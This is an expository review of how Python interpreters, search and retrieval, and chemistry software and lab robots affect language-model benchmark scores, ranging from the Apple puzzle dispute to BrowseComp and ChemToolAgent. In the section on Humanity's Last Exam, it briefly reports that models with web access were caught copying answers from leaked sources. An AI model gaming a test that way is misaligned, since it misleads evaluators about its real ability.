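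One worked solution in the paper shows how a model can turn a less obvious problem into a computation. The question concerns a polygon with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of length *b*, which fits inside a circle of radius *a* + *b*. It asks for how many pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists with *a* different from *b*. The model first reasoned in text. With *x* standing for *a*/(*a* + *b*), it reduced the geometry to one equation:

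*m* · arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* · arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

The model had to find the equation itself. It then wrote a program that tried all 10,000 pairs and checked for a change of sign, which indicates a solution. The program printed 940, which the model gave as its answer. At 20 tokens per pair, the same search in text would have taken 200,000 tokens, about twelve times the limit.

Gemini rated each problem based on its statement and an outline of one solution. A problem whose outline relies on an elegant argument would get a low rating even if it also had a crude numerical solution. The result therefore shows that code helps on problems that people usually solve by insight, but not that the model's own insight improved.

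Code can also support a guess that the model can't prove. In another example, the model had to find the largest number λ with a certain property of the roots of two cubic polynomials. It tried a simple case and guessed √3, then used Python to find the roots in several other cases. Finally, it wrote an attempted proof. One step is the false claim that whenever such a cubic has a root *a* + *bi* with a non-zero imaginary part, |*b*|/|*a*| must exceed √3. The cubic *z*³ + 3*z*² + 3.01*z* + 1.01 has the required form and a root at −1 + 0.1*i*, where the ratio is 0.1. Lin and Xu present the example as a move from experiment to "a rigorous algebraic proof". A test that checks only the final answer doesn't distinguish a sound proof from a good guess backed by a few numerical trials.

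Bai and colleagues divided problems from AIME 2024 and OlymMATH into algebra, number theory, combinatorics and geometry. Code improved scores substantially in the first three but only marginally in geometry, and training the model to use Python did not close the gap. Their explanation is that geometry depends on setting up the right picture, and precise calculation can't correct a wrong one. The polygon problem fits this account, since the program became useful only after the model had found the equation.

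### How models use the interpreter

A model with access to Python doesn't always use it well. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained to reason in text, to solve 100 problems with an interpreter available. It wrote code on about half of them. When the researchers began its reasoning with a sentence proposing to solve the problem with several Python calls, the share rose to 90%. Even then, it often did a long calculation in text before running code to check it, or redid the calculation in text after Python had returned the correct result.

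To correct these habits, Li and colleagues inserted hints by hand into the model's worked solutions to 30 problems. They added a remark that Python would be simpler where the model began a tedious calculation, and an instruction not to recheck Python's arithmetic where it began to do so. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the edited solutions. The trained model averaged 77.8% on five mathematics tests, about the same as the 77.5% the original scored when reasoning in text, but it used about 30% fewer tokens.

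Li and colleagues list this text-only original at 59.0% on AIME 2025, higher than two models of the same size that other groups had trained to use Python, START-32B (47.1%) and ReTool-R1-32B (54.3%). Differences in training may explain the gap, but the results still conflict with the assumption that a model with a tool can always do at least as well as it would in text alone. The nine Omni-MATH problems that only the text model solved are weaker evidence, because a model that rarely solves a problem may miss it in all 256 attempts by chance.

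Calling Python earlier and more often doesn't necessarily help. Lin and Xu trained one version of their model to use code earlier. On AIME 2025, it first called Python after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and averaged 3.3 rounds of code per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy did not change detectably.

When a program crashes, the interpreter returns an error message, which gives the model a reason to revise its work. Bai and colleagues examined 960 responses to AIME problems and found that 39.4% of the correct ones included code that had failed to run. They suggest that these failures may help the model reach correct solutions by prompting it to reconsider.

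That does happen, but their figures suggest it is uncommon. Among the 345 correct responses, about 136 contained failed code, and the final program ran in only about 17 of these. The other 119 or so reached the right answer even though their last program crashed, perhaps by finishing in text or relying on an earlier result. Failed code was more common in wrong responses, at 64.0%. Responses in which all the code ran were correct about 49% of the time, compared with about 26% of those with a failure. Hard problems probably cause both more crashes and more wrong answers, so the crashes themselves may do little harm.

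Working code can be misleading too. In 36.0% of the wrong responses, every program ran without an error. An interpreter reports a misspelt variable, but it cannot detect that a valid program solves the wrong equation. Bai and colleagues suspect that an error-free run makes the model less likely to check its reasoning.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of models without tools that led to a public argument about whether such tests are fair. They gave several models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for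 eight. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its extended thinking mode, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time and began to fail at around eight disks. The accuracy of every reasoning model in the study fell to near zero as the puzzles grew. As the models approached that point, they also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models have trouble with exact computation and may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

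In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes roughly 328,000 tokens, but the Apple researchers allowed only 64,000. Lawsen asked several models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution, and they answered with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact score and says there were too few trials for firm statistics. The models only had to write the function, and Lawsen doesn't report that they ran it. The experiment therefore changed the form of the answer and did not test a tool directly, although an interpreter could have turned a correct function into the full list of moves.

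Lawsen also found that the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve versions of the River Crossing puzzle that have no solution. In the puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the original experiments for including unsolvable puzzles.

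In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still holds. Models mostly fail River Crossing with three or more pairs, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. In Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255, long before the list of moves could reach the token limit. Lawsen accepts that the failures begin well below that limit and suggests that models stop early to avoid a long answer. Stopping early might explain an incomplete list, but it doesn't explain an illegal move near the start.

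Accumulated small errors are a better but incomplete explanation. Lawsen points out that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. This rules out bad luck in sampling, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one. They also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12, which is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate.

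Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose. They compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly, so the teacher can see whether they understand the method. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also common enough that a model could probably reproduce one from its training text. This is a good reason not to treat Lawsen's result as evidence that models can plan, and it limits what can be inferred from it about puzzles with no well-known program.

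They are less convincing when they ask how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could write complex code, because writing a rule once is a different task from applying it 255 times without a mistake. Lawsen lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models that wrote the function for 15 disks, and the same model had trouble listing the moves for eight.

Other researchers gave models real tools. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) added a Python interpreter and a scratchpad, which eases the limit on answer length, and reports that reasoning models did better on Apple's puzzles with proper tool use. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), who work at the drug company Pfizer, argue in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that flaws in the original test confound its conclusion. According to The Decoder, models in their own experiments solved harder puzzles when they had tools.

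The two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret the results. The Apple study measured how far models can carry out a long procedure in text, and most of its evidence on that question holds up. But it gives a poor estimate of what the same models could do with Python, at least on a puzzle that a short, familiar program can solve.

Some puzzles remain hard for models even with tools. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compared direct answers with an approach that lets a model check and revise its solution over many steps, which is a broader change than adding Python. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 24 of 84 puzzles when answering directly and 28 with the multi-step approach. Models with weaker reasoning gained up to 30 percentage points.

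## Search and retrieval

*Retrieval* means fetching text from a search engine or a collection of documents and putting it into the model's context. Developers connect the model to these sources because a Python interpreter can calculate with facts but can't supply ones that the model lacks.

Without retrieval, a model depends on its *weights*, or *parameters*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. As the model learns to predict its training text, it becomes able to reproduce many of the facts in that text, especially common ones. Researchers call this *parametric knowledge*. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they measure it with "closed-book" tests, which ask the model for facts without giving it any outside source.

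A language model can use the knowledge in its weights without searching, but that knowledge is limited to what was in the training text, and a reader can't trace it back to a source. A search can retrieve a page published an hour ago, and the reader can open it. However, the model can use the page's contents only while they remain in its context, and the search may have found the wrong page.

### Retrieval in place of a larger model

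If many of a large model's parameters store facts, a small model that can look facts up might perform as well. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* with a model called RETRO, which processes text in chunks of 64 tokens. Software turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar content, and finds the chunks with the nearest embeddings in a database of 1.75 trillion tokens. RETRO receives each match with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, and uses them to predict the next chunk of the text it is processing.

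RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters that retrieves passages from a database, predicted text in a varied collection called the Pile about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which are roughly 25 times larger. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, RETRO scored 45.5%, while a model of nearly the same size that the researchers trained without retrieval scored 30.4%. Retrieval gave no advantage in predicting mathematics exercises or chat logs from a technical help forum, probably because the matching passages were not useful. Some of the gain elsewhere came from copying, since parts of the test documents were also in the database. But retrieval also helped on Wikipedia articles added or heavily edited months after the researchers collected the database.

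*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis et al., 2022) trained the search component along with the language model, so that the search component learned to rank documents higher when they made the correct answer more probable. After training on 64 example questions, the 11-billion-parameter model scored 42.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 39.6% for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. PaLM was given examples only in its prompt, so retrieval was not the only difference between the two.

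Retrieval compensated less well for small model size on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, than on Natural Questions. It raised an 11-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 36.1% to 43.4%, but Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval, scored 67.5%. On Natural Questions, Chinchilla scored 35.5%, well below Atlas. Retrieved documents apparently made up for a lack of memorised facts better than for a lack of whatever else the larger model had learned.

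A correct answer after a search doesn't prove that the search helped. Izacard and colleagues read the passages Atlas retrieved for 50 MMLU questions it answered correctly. In 28% of cases, the passages contained everything needed to answer, and in another 44% they offered some useful background. In the remaining 28%, they contained nothing that obviously made the question easier.

Retrieval has a clearer advantage when facts change. For example, the footballer Theo Walcott played for Arsenal in 2017 and Everton in 2020. On questions about 2017 such as which team he played for, Atlas scored 57.7% with a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, while a closed-book model trained on the same questions scored 12.1%. A developer can update Atlas by replacing the copy of Wikipedia, without retraining the model.

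### Rare facts and well-known facts

Retrieval helps more with some facts than others. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, generated 14,000 questions from templates such as "Who was the director of [subj]?" and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 20 billion parameters scored 16% and the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 on these questions.

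On popular subjects, GPT-3 did at least as well without retrieval. Over the whole set, adding the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph changed 17% of its answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, a net gain of only seven points.

Most of the damage came from bad search results. When retrieval spoiled an answer, the paragraph contained the correct one only 14% of the time, compared with 88% when retrieval fixed an answer. The published percentages also allow a comparison on the same questions with and without the paragraph:

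| | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph contains the answer | 51% | 84% |
| Paragraph lacks the answer | 22% | 10% |

When the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer, GPT-3 got about two thirds of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly wrong. It got a few others right that it would otherwise have missed, so its score on these questions fell by about half. Since 58% of the paragraphs lacked the answer, a better search component could have increased the gain from retrieval without any change to GPT-3. Mallen and colleagues instead tried retrieving paragraphs only for questions about less popular subjects. In their best version, GPT-3 wrote its own background paragraph before answering the other questions. This version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike.

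It is less clear how far this harm persists in newer models. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one paragraph for every question, whereas a current agent can skip the search, reject a poor result or try again. In the medical tests by Wang and colleagues, search still gave a small net gain on the MMLU questions, most of which the agent could already answer without it. That net gain could hide some questions that the agent got wrong because it searched. Newer models can also search too little. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, attributes a weak result on open-ended research tasks to this and to too much reliance on parametric knowledge.

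### BrowseComp

RETRO and Atlas answer questions for which one passage is often enough. In 2025, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that usually require many searches. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the question writers started with the answer, a person, place or thing, and then listed properties that together should identify it. One question asks for a short-lived television series from the 1990s with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another who was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement.

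Checking the name of the series takes a cast list and three biographies, but finding it may require going through the casts of many forgotten shows, because probably no single page mentions all the clues. The method's weakness is that a writer can confirm that the intended answer fits but can't easily rule out every other series.

According to *LakeQA* (2026), the writers also tested each question's difficulty by making up to five simple searches to check that none revealed the answer. They added conditions if another person could find the answer within ten minutes. They confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built for long web searches, failed to solve the question.

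In OpenAI's own tests, as Allabadi and colleagues report them, most research agents scored below 10%, but the best, Deep Research, scored about 50%. Web access therefore helped Deep Research far more than it helped some other systems. Deep Research also had specialised training and used much more computation on each question, so the comparison doesn't show what made the difference. The test's writers kept only questions that ChatGPT with browsing had failed, so a low score for a similar system was partly built into the test and isn't evidence that browsing was useless to ChatGPT on ordinary questions.

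An experiment by Allabadi and colleagues shows how much the search procedure can matter. They started with an open-source agent that writes one query, opens the top result and answers from that page. This agent, a research system from Anthropic and one from Google each failed to solve any of 60 BrowseComp questions. The researchers then made the open-source agent split each question into smaller ones, search for each in turn, record what it found and propose further searches. This version solved six. With only 60 questions, a system that solves none could still have a true success rate of up to about 5%.

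### Where searches fail

BrowseComp scores depend on the quality of both the search engine and the model. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the two by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They kept the 830 questions for which annotators could confirm that the collection contained all the evidence. This let them pair any model with any *retriever*, the program that ranks documents for a query. BM25, the older of the two retrievers below, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares embeddings, as RETRO's search does.

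| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

In each column of scores, every model searched the same documents with the same retriever, yet scores range from 3.5% to 55.9% in one column and from 10.4% to 70.1% in the other. This is stronger evidence than the original BrowseComp comparison that the value of search depends on the model. Chen and colleagues don't report scores without tools in these comparisons, so the figures don't show how much tools improved each model's performance.

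An agent answering such a question has to write a query, rank the documents, read some of them, decide whether to search again, and answer, and it can fail at any of these steps.

A bad query can make the right document almost impossible to find. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as the query, BM25's top five results contained only 1.2% of the evidence documents, and the embedding retriever's contained 14.5%. The evidence for one question is spread over about six documents on average, and each document may match only one clue. An agent therefore needs to search for clues separately and choose ones specific enough to narrow the results. Searching for actors born in Tennessee, for instance, would return far too many people.

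Ranking made a large difference even when the agents wrote their own queries. Changing the retriever more than doubled the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 gained less, 14 points, perhaps because it could make up for poor results by searching again. Ranking also gets harder as a collection grows. Expanding the collection to 9.8 million documents lowered Qwen3-32B's score with the embedding retriever from 10.4% to 7.1%.

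An agent can also find the right document but miss the relevant part. To save money, Chen and colleagues showed the models only the first 512 tokens of each result. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents containing the answer had it in those first 512 tokens. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents, which it did about twice per question. Qwen3-32B had the same option but used it only about once every four questions on average, and its score rose by only 1.3 points.

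A model that stops too soon can't recover from a bad first search. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, despite an explicit instruction to use the search tool. The smaller gpt-oss-20B made about two searches at its low effort setting and scored 13.4%, while at its high setting it made about 24 and scored 34.6%. The high setting also lets the model reason at greater length, so the extra searches may not explain the whole gain. Frequent searching is also not enough by itself. With BM25, gpt-oss-20B made slightly more searches than GPT-5 but scored 21.1%, compared with 55.9%.

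Long searches fill the context with old results. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a harness for BrowseComp that allows up to 1,000 steps and starts managing the context at 72,000 tokens. One of the strategies tested, "Discard-all", scored 66.0%.

Finally, the model has to turn what it finds into an answer. With the embedding retriever, Claude Opus 4 retrieved 51% of the evidence documents and GPT-4.1 retrieved 37%, but their scores were nearly the same, so Claude Opus 4 evidently made less use of what it found. A wrong answer can also come with high confidence. Chen and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. With BM25, GPT-4.1's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 69 percentage points. Because its accuracy was 14.6%, nearly all of that gap must be overconfidence.

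Chen and colleagues gave the models all the evidence documents directly to measure how much of the failure came from search. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% correctly, and Qwen3-32B 83.3%. Qwen3-32B had been far behind GPT-4.1 when the models had to search, so its main weakness was finding the evidence. But this test was easier than a perfect search would be in practice, because it also removed the irrelevant documents that an agent has to reject.

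### Recent BrowseComp scores

The strongest models now solve about nine in ten of the original BrowseComp questions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that model at 91.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 87.4%. With 1,266 questions, chance alone can move a score near 90% by about 1.6 points in either direction, so the order of the top three means little.

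Differences in set-up can change scores by more than that. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard that collects published results, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% with several agents working together. It also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, nearly two points above the figure in OpenAI's table. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, tested four models with four search providers and different limits on the number of searches. Its best result was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 turns.

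These scores don't show how much of the success is due to search. OpenAI's table has no BrowseComp scores without browsing, and the questions have been public since 2025, so newer models may have learned some of the answers in training. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, MiniMax M2.5 solved nearly half of BrowseComp without search tools.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Some developers publish both scores for Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. A web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview. *HLE With Tools*, a page on the benchmark-score site LLM Reference, quotes DeepSeek's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

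| Model | No tools | With tools | Uplift in points | Error reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% | 2.0 |

DeepSeek's model gained more on all three scales, and tools cut its deficit to Claude Mythos Preview from 14.1 points to 4.7. This may be because search supplied facts that Claude Mythos Preview already had in its weights. But each company ran its own tests, and DeepSeek did not describe its toolset. Anthropic's toolset included web search, page fetching and code execution, with up to three million tokens per question, so its model's 7.9-point gain doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

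The companies may also have differed in how strictly they guarded against leaked answers. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had evidently taken it from one. Anthropic (2026) lowered the with-tools score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check found three more cases of cheating. The correction was tiny, but Anthropic had already done some filtering, so it doesn't show how much leaked answers would inflate the score on an unfiltered test.

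OpenAI's announcement gives only with-tools scores for this exam. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in the table on BrowseComp, but on this exam it scored 57.2%, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.0%), Claude Fable 5 (63.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (63.6%). Without no-tools scores, readers cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra gained less from its tools or started from a lower score. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra with them.

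## Chemistry software and laboratory equipment

Besides general-purpose tools such as search engines and Python interpreters, chemists use software built for one job, such as predicting the product of a reaction, and machines that carry out experiments. A language model can operate both because the software accepts molecules written as text and the machines accept written commands.

SMILES, the usual notation for molecules, represents ethanol as CCO, with one letter for each carbon or oxygen atom. Language models from 2023 and 2024 could barely read it. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025), GPT-4o correctly counted the carbon atoms in SMILES strings 4% of the time.

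### From a request to a compound

ChemCrow gives GPT-4 tools for searching the web and the scientific literature, running Python, looking up and modifying molecules, checking safety and working with reactions. Two of the reaction tools use neural networks from IBM, one to predict what a set of reactants will form and the other to plan a synthesis and translate it into steps for a machine. A third tool asks the user for permission, then sends the steps to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic platform.

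Given short requests, ChemCrow used the RoboRXN platform to make DEET, a common insect repellent, and three known catalysts. All four runs produced the intended compound. RoboRXN often rejects computer-generated procedures, for example because they specify too little solvent, and a chemist normally has to correct them. ChemCrow used the platform's error messages to revise each procedure until it passed.

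In another experiment, Bran and colleagues asked ChemCrow to find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths, with peak absorption at 369 nanometres. ChemCrow cleaned data on known molecules, trained a small statistical model on it and used that model to choose a candidate from a library. Chemists then made the molecule and measured its peak at 336 nanometres, 33 below the target, which Bran and colleagues consider approximately right. They made only one molecule and did not compare it with a candidate chosen another way, so the experiment doesn't show how much ChemCrow improved the search.

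### Expert chemists and a GPT-4 grader

Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools on 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical logic. Four expert chemists rated the answers for accuracy, reasoning and completeness. To hide which system wrote each answer, the team shuffled the order and added a step that rewrote ChemCrow's output as an ordinary summary.

The experts strongly preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4, especially on the harder tasks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) reports accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. White helped build ChemCrow. The experts rated the two systems' reasoning about equally, which Bran and colleagues had expected because GPT-4 does the reasoning in both.

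GPT-4 without tools did better than ChemCrow on easy tasks, such as planning a synthesis of DEET or paracetamol. Bran and colleagues explain that GPT-4's training text already contained the information it needed, so it could give fuller answers from memory. They had also told ChemCrow to prefer its tools to its own knowledge, to show what the tools could do. ChemCrow might have done better on these tasks without that instruction.

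Bran and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and it scored GPT-4 without tools above ChemCrow. For one of the catalysts, ChemCrow proposed a one-step synthesis that the experts rated highly. GPT-4 without tools proposed a long route that included unnecessary steps and did not lead to the catalyst. The grader gave this route the higher mark and wrote that it showed "a deep understanding of organic synthesis". It apparently rewarded fluent, complete-looking answers because it couldn't check the chemistry. Anyone relying on this grader would have concluded that the tools made GPT-4 worse.

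### Search, manuals and a liquid-handling robot

Another group built a similar system in the same year. Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) describe in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, uses GPT-4 as a planner with four commands. They let it search the web, run Python, consult technical documentation and run an experiment. Boiko and colleagues demonstrated six tasks:

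- planning syntheses of known compounds
- finding information in equipment manuals
- running commands in a remote laboratory
- controlling a liquid-handling robot
- combining several instruments and sources of data
- improving the yield of a reaction by using earlier results

Boiko and colleagues tested synthesis planning by comparing models with and without web search on seven compounds. They scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. GPT-4 with search scored 5 in every trial for four compounds, including aspirin and paracetamol, and was the only system to pass on ibuprofen. But it scored lower than some models without search on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, possibly because both compounds are so common. Search helped GPT-3.5 much less than GPT-4, mainly because GPT-3.5 did not follow the instructions on output format. The test is small, and Boiko and colleagues acknowledge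 that the scoring is subjective.

With the relevant documentation in its context, GPT-4 wrote working code for two systems it did not know. One was a module of the robot that heats and shakes samples, which came out after GPT-4's training data ended. The other was the programming language used by Emerald Cloud Lab, a company whose instruments customers operate remotely. In a test on a caffeine sample at Emerald, the code ran successfully, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the liquid, a fault in the measurement that someone still needed to notice.

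In the most demanding demonstration, which combined all of these tools, Boiko and colleagues asked Coscientist to perform two cross-coupling reactions, which use palladium to join carbon atoms and are important in making medicines. Coscientist looked the reactions up online, chose suitable reagents from those on the robot's plate, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program called a command that did not exist, so Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected the program. People moved the plates between instruments but made none of the decisions. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

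Coscientist, which uses GPT-4, was given a task that involved identifying coloured liquids from the light they absorbed. It could take measurements with an instrument and process them in Python, but it solved the problem only after a prompt told it to think about how different colours absorb light.

### Large gains on specialised tasks and losses on exams

Measuring how often chemistry tools help requires more than demonstrations on a few tasks. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) repaired some of ChemCrow's tools, added others and tested the resulting 29 tools on more than a thousand questions. They compared their agent with the same language models answering without tools. The table gives the results on four specialised tasks with 50 questions each, along with the scores of specialised models that are not language models. In *retrosynthesis*, the system works backwards from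 a product to the reactants that could make it.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% | 54% |
| Reaction prediction | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% | 78% |
| Retrosynthesis | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% | 42% |
| Side-effect prediction | 44% | 70% | 62% | 68% | 70% |

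However, the same toolset usually lowered scores on chemistry exams. MMLU-Chemistry covers school and college chemistry, SciBench-Chemistry consists of college calculations, and GPQA-Chemistry contains difficult graduate-level questions.

| Exam | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Chemistry | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
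| SciBench-Chemistry | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| GPQA-Chemistry | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

With tools, GPT-4o answered only about seven fewer questions correctly on MMLU-Chemistry, which has 70 questions here, and about six fewer on GPQA-Chemistry, which has 93. Yu and colleagues had removed MMLU questions that every model answered correctly in early trials, which probably makes the difference in scores larger than it would be on a full exam. But both models had lower average scores with tools on both exams over three runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

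The losses conflict with Lin and Xu's assumption that a model can ignore its tools when they don't help. One of the 29 tools passed questions to the same model, GPT-4o, without tools, so the agent could have used it to get plain GPT-4o's answer.

The harness and instructions may have lowered the agent's scores as much as the tools did. The models without tools reasoned step by step, while the agent had to follow a cycle of thought, action and observation. When Yu and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompts, Claude scored 82.9% on MMLU-Chemistry with tools and 78.6% without. GPT-4o's deficit with tools shrank from 9.5 points to 3.3.

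### What went wrong

A chemistry expert and two doctoral students examined the GPT-4o agent's errors. On the specialised tasks, 101 of the 102 errors were tool errors. In most of these, the agent chose the right tool and passed on the tool's wrong prediction. In the one other case, the agent typed the label "SMILES:" in front of a molecule, and the tool rejected the input.

On MMLU-Chemistry, more than 90% of the 64 errors were reasoning errors. In one example, the agent had to find how far apart, in hertz, the signals of two compounds would be in a carbon-13 spectrum taken on a 600 MHz instrument. Python multiplied the difference of 51.2 parts per million by 600 and returned 30,720 Hz. The arithmetic was right, but the agent had overlooked the words "carbon-13". Carbon-13 nuclei resonate at about a quarter of the instrument's nominal frequency, so the answer should have been about 7,700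 Hz.

Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools, preparing their inputs and interpreting their outputs distracts the model from the question, and that tool results may confuse it when they are wrong or contradict its existing knowledge. Both explanations are plausible, but the error counts don't establish either. A model without tools can't make a tool error, so nearly all of plain GPT-4o's mistakes on the exam would also count as reasoning errors. To show that tools caused more reasoning errors, they would have needed to classify the mistakes made with and without tools in the same way.

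### Tools that do the task and tools that extend reasoning

Yu and colleagues' results support a distinction between two ways of using a tool. A reaction predictor receives almost the same question as the agent and returns the answer. A Python interpreter performs one step of a solution that the model still has to work out. A simple formula shows why this matters. Let *r* be the probability that the model asks the tool the right question and uses the result correctly, and let *a* be the probability that the tool answers that question correctly. If the model can't detect or correct the tool's mistakes, then

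score ≈ *r* × *a*

When a tool does the whole task, *r* can be close to 1, and the tool's accuracy *a* limits the score. On reaction prediction and retrosynthesis, GPT-4o with tools scored 78% and 42%, the same as the specialised models. The agent's tools for these tasks use the same type of neural network as those models. When a model uses Python on an exam question, *a* is close to 1 for the calculation, and the score depends mostly on *r*, which reflects the model's understanding of the chemistry.

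The two uses should also affect the gap between stronger and weaker models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 10 points on reaction prediction without tools but by only 2 points with them, because both agents relied on the same predictor. On GPQA-Chemistry, Claude's lead was 11.8 points without tools and 12.1 with them. On SciBench-Chemistry, the models were level without tools, and Claude led by 5.8 points with them. Yu and colleagues attribute Claude's gain on SciBench-Chemistry largely to its frequent use of Python for calculations.

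Changing the tools but not the model greatly affected scores on the specialised tasks. GPT-4o scored 2% on converting SMILES to IUPAC names and 8% on retrosynthesis with ChemCrow's original toolset, and 70% and 42% with the improved set. ChemCrow also lacked a good tool for predicting side effects, and its toolset lowered GPT-4o's score on that task from 44% to 36% and Claude's from 62% to 32%. A suitable tool raised the scores to 70% and 68%.

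An agent can score higher or lower than the specialised model it uses as a tool. The agent beat the specialised model's 54% on name conversion, probably because its conversion tool could also look molecules up in databases. When generating molecules from descriptions, Claude with tools got 44% exactly right, compared with 32% for the specialised model. But on one set of toxicity questions, Claude with tools scored 58%, while the specialised model scored 90%. Yu and colleagues describe one way an agent can do worse than its tool. GPT-4o's agent got a correct prediction from one tool that a molecule was probably not toxic, but then checked a database through another tool, got the opposite answer and accepted it.

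The same tool can have either role, depending on the task. A synthesis planner answers a retrosynthesis question by itself, but in ChemCrow's work on the insect repellent it was one step in a longer job. *LabFactory* (2026), in which AI agents build software laboratories for particular scientific tasks, reports a similar division. In some laboratories a trained predictor produces the result, while in others a language model uses the tools and knowledge that the agent assembled. The Virtual Lab, a group of language-model agents that designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments), also uses bioinformatics programs to score its candidates, according to *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025).

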